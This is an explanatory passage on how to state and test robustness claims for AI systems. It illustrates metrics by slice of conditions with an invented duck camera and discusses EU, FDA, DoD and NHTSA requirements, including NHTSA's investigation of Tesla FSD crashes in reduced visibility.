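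If the advertisement has room for only one line, the line could be "right on 90% of night images without a decoy and 40% with one", which is hardly longer than the original claim.

### Average, worst slice, gap or minimum

A maker with dozens of slices will probably want to summarise them in one number, and which number they choose affects which camera looks best. The table compares the original camera with three invented alternatives. In every slice, 40% of the images show a duck, so a camera that never reports one is right 60% of the time.

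| | Original | Improved by day | Repaired at night | Never answers "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no decoy | 98% | 99% | 96% | 60% |
| Day, decoy | 90% | 90% | 88% | 60% |
| Night, no decoy | 90% | 90% | 88% | 60% |
| Night, decoy | 40% | 40% | 86% | 60% |
| Average over all images | 95.9% | 96.7% | 94.4% | 60% |
| Worst slice | 40% | 40% | 86% | 60% |
| Largest gap, in points | 58 | 59 | 10 | 0 |
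| Slices at 85% or more | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Improvements on common conditions raise the average more than improvements on rare ones. Gaining one point on easy daytime images raises it by 0.8 points, more than a perfect score on night images with a decoy would. A developer judged by the average would have little reason to improve the worst slice.

Judging a model by its largest gap favors equal scores, even when they are all bad. The useless camera has no gap. The maker could also cut the original camera's gap from 58 points to 20 by lowering its scores in the other three slices to 60%, without improving the worst slice. Mahin and colleagues' ranking of driving detectors had a milder form of this problem, because it favored the smallest relative loss instead of the highest scores. A gap helps show where a model struggles, but a claim that quotes one should also give the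 two scores.

Worst-slice accuracy can't be improved by lowering accuracy on the better slices, but it is higher for the useless camera (60%) than for the original (40%). This is partly a problem with accuracy itself, since balanced accuracy on night images with a decoy is 50% for both cameras. Worst-slice accuracy also doesn't change when only the other slices improve, and it tends to fall as the tester examines more slices.

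A minimum for each slice is the only one of the four that the repaired camera meets and the other three cameras fail. Its main weakness is that the result depends on the pass mark the tester chooses. At 90%, the original camera passes three slices and the repaired one passes only one, so reporting the number of slices passed could make the repaired camera look worse. It is better to require every slice to pass, with a separate mark for each if some errors do more harm than others. The average is still worth reporting as a forecast of how often the camera will be right, as long as the maker states the mix of conditions.

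### Fixing the slices and pass marks before the test

A maker who can change the slices after seeing the scores can pass almost any test. Suppose the maker looks at the original camera's results, decides that decoys at night are unrealistic, and drops those 100 images. Without any change to the camera, average accuracy rises to 96.5%, worst-slice accuracy from 40% to 90%, and the largest gap falls from 58 points to 8. Leaving out the slice might be reasonable at a pond where nobody uses decoys, but a reader can trust that reason only if the maker gave it before the test.

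Anyone making a robustness claim also has to specify whether the pass mark applies to the measured score or to the lower end of the interval. The repaired camera got 86 of 100 images right at night with a decoy, which is above a mark of 85%. But the interval runs from 78% to 91%, so the camera's true accuracy might be well below the mark.

Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 85% gives stronger evidence but needs more images. A camera with a true accuracy of 90% would pass only about half the time on a slice of 200 images, and would need about 470 images for a nine-in-ten chance of passing. The tester therefore has to choose the pass mark before collecting images, or the important slices may be too small for even a good camera to pass reliably.

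Even when a slice is fixed, repeatedly using it to choose between models can inflate the reported score. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the camera, all with a true accuracy of 60% at night with a decoy, and tests each on the same 100 images. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best score will average about 69%, which overstates that version's accuracy by 9 points. On the 8,000 daytime images without a decoy, choosing the best of 20 equally good versions would add only 0.3 points, so reuse inflates scores much more on small slices than on large ones. Versions of one model usually make many of the same errors, which reduces the inflation, but developers can increase it by studying the images between versions and designing changes around them.

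The usual protection against tuning to the test images is to keep two sets of images with the same slices. Developers use one as often as they like, and an independent tester uses the other only for the final result. If the camera fails and the developers try again, the tester can tell them which slices failed without showing them the images. Each report still gives the developers some information about the test set, so the claim should include the number of versions the tester scored, and the tester should replace the images after a few rounds.

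Fixing the slices in advance shouldn't stop anyone from reporting a failure that turns up later. If the tester notices during the test that water on the lens causes misses, the maker should publish this separately, as an observation that needs a new test.

### What official documents ask for

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical and biometric products, to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the systems against them. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no number. It also requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy and how the provider measured it.

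The Act sets more precise reporting requirements for groups of people than for conditions such as night. The technical documentation must state the system's accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom it is intended to be used, and Article 13 requires the instructions to include performance for such groups where appropriate. For conditions, Article 13 requires the instructions to name known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A provider could arguably satisfy this by writing that darkness reduces accuracy, without saying by how much.

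These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 as the new starting dates for high-risk systems. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. The draft recommends that makers of medical devices report performance for relevant subgroups, with confidence intervals. The subgroups can be based on patients' age and sex and on conditions of capture, such as the hospital and equipment. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

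The FDA draft includes an example of a model card, a short document that describes a model and its test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the format as a voluntary practice. A card states what the model is for, the factors likely to affect it, the metrics and thresholds, and the data used to test it. The factors include groups of people, the camera and the surroundings, and the results should cover both single factors and combinations of them. The rewritten duck claim would fit into a card almost unchanged. However, a developer who publishes a card voluntarily also chooses the factors, and may leave out the one on which the model fails.

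The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, explains that results from particular tests of AI systems are hard to generalise, partly because the models can be sensitive to small input changes and depend in complex ways on their training data. Frequent changes to the system during development make this worse. The guidebook therefore recommends involving testers from the start to help write requirements that a realistic test programme can check. Testers couldn't check "robust to night" without a more precise requirement, such as "right on at least 85% of images below 3 lux, both with and without a decoy", which at least specifies what to photograph.

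A US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, specifies both test conditions and a pass mark. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued it in 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. A car must stop without touching a pedestrian mannequin both in daylight of at least 2,000 lux and in darkness of at most 0.2 lux. Good results in daylight can't make up for a collision in the dark, as they could if the results were averaged.

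Even so, the rule doesn't test every situation in darkness. NHTSA tests only in daylight whether a car stops for a child running out from behind parked vehicles. The test conditions also exclude rain, fog and driving toward a low sun, so the results are easier to repeat but provide little evidence of how the car brakes in poor visibility.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has been separately investigating poor-visibility crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes using only cameras while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the case on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and the general question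 of whether FSD could detect and respond to reduced visibility.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), this stage focuses more narrowly on whether the system can recognise that its cameras are impaired and warn the driver in time. The number of crashes had grown to nine, including the fatal one, and NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

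A tester would therefore need to score both how well FSD detects other vehicles and people in glare or fog, and how well Tesla's degradation detector, the software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired, recognises those conditions. If the detector works, the driver can take over when FSD can't handle the conditions. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector either didn't recognise the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

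Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash. From its own analysis, Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time, which doesn't necessarily mean it would have prevented them. A companion NHTSA summary with the same title and date cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla claimed that a breakthrough called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

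NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on July 2, asks for much of what a slice-based claim should contain.

| Subject | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Performance by condition | The greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear, well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
| Severity | Measurements such as visibility range or fog density for each result |
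| Number of examples | The size of the training, validation and test sets, and how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust |
| Errors | True and false positives and true and false negatives for two versions of the detector |
| Threshold | The cut-off for each version, and whether photon counting led Tesla to change it |
| Timing | The time from an obstruction coming into view until the system recognises it, warns the driver and disengages |
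| Trade-offs | How changes meant to reduce false braking affected the detector's other errors |

It is useful for a robustness claim to report the timing of detections along with the usual measures. A car at 60 miles an hour covers about 27 metres each second, so a warning one second before a crash would hardly help the driver, though an ordinary table of errors would count it as a correct detection. A tester could set a minimum warning time and count later alerts as misses. The trade-off between false alarms and misses also matters, because a developer can easily stop a detector from giving false alarms by raising its threshold, but the detector will then miss more fog.

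The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear". A footnote explains that wipers may clear general rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with bright light shining into a camera. The case is therefore not about night driving in general. The definition makes sense for finding a defect, but it would make a poor slice for comparing two cars, because the same low sun could count as reduced visibility for one car and not for another with better exposure control. Physical measurements, such as the angle of the sun, would put both cars in the same slice.

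NHTSA also questioned Tesla about public statements that amount to robustness claims. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla had written that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asked whether each statement matched what the system was designed to do and what it had done in testing or on the road. Supporting the claim about "all conditions" would require results for far more conditions than the duck camera's table covers.

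This evidence does not establish that the vehicles have a defect. NHTSA wrote that the available data "raise concerns", and the engineering analysis is meant to examine them. To calculate a crash rate for poor visibility, NHTSA would need the distance driven with FSD in those conditions, not just the number of crashes (nine) and the number of vehicles with FSD (3.2 million). In its letter, NHTSA requested mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility.

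KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* says NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. Tesla's answers to the letter were due on August 12, 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those on individual crashes, internal tests and software changes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a separate crash on October 13, 2026, treats the visibility case as still open and lists no recall from it.

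### Monitoring by slice after release

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Tracking performance by slice after release requires the system to record conditions from the first day, because it may be impossible to work out later how foggy a road was.

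The owner of the pond camera can monitor the mix of conditions without knowing any correct answers. If decoys at night rise from 1% to 5% of all images, and ordinary daytime images fall from 80% to 76%, expected accuracy drops from 95.9% to 93.6% even if the camera's accuracy in each slice is the same as in the test. The owner can also monitor how often the camera reports a duck in each slice. In the test, it reported one in 306 of the 900 night images without a decoy, or 34%. If that falls to 15%, either some ducks have left or the camera is missing more of them.

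The owner can settle which it is only by checking images, and should include some in which the camera reported nothing. Suppose the camera takes 1,000 night images without a decoy, 400 of which show a duck. At the tested error rates, it will report a duck in 340 images, 20 of them wrongly, and miss 80 ducks in the other 660. An owner who reviews only the reports will find the false alarms but none of the missed ducks. A random sample of 100 of the 660 images without a report would contain about 12 of the missed ducks.

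The owner should draw the sample separately from each slice. Among 400 images chosen at random from the whole stream, only about four would show a decoy at night. Taking 100 from each of the four slices would measure accuracy on that slice to within about 10 percentage points, and the owner could still estimate overall accuracy by weighting each slice by its actual share. But checking four slices every month means 48 checks a year. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the owner should expect two or three false alarms a year even when nothing has changed. A surprising result is therefore a reason to check more images before replacing the camera.

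Incident reports can reveal conditions that nobody thought to sample, as reports of the first four crashes did for FSD. They are a poor measure of how common failures are, because people report crashes more often than near misses and may not know which system was active or what impaired the camera.

Every software update requires repeating the tests on all the slices, including those the update wasn't meant to change. Engineers use the word "regression" when something that used to work stops working. NHTSA noticed that Tesla often uses "regressions" as a metric in its internal documents, and asked for the exact definition, any earlier definitions and comparisons between versions. A count of regressions would be hard to interpret without knowing the slices in which they occurred, since ten new errors on clear roads may call for different repairs than ten in fog.

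Installing a fix doesn't prove that it works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles to improve the safeguards against misuse of Autopilot, another of its driver-assistance systems, and delivered the remedy as a software update. Digital Trends reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy four months later, after finding crashes in cars that already had it. Even if Tesla updates the degradation detector in every car, finding out whether it recognises fog sooner will require comparing the old and new versions in fog of similar density.
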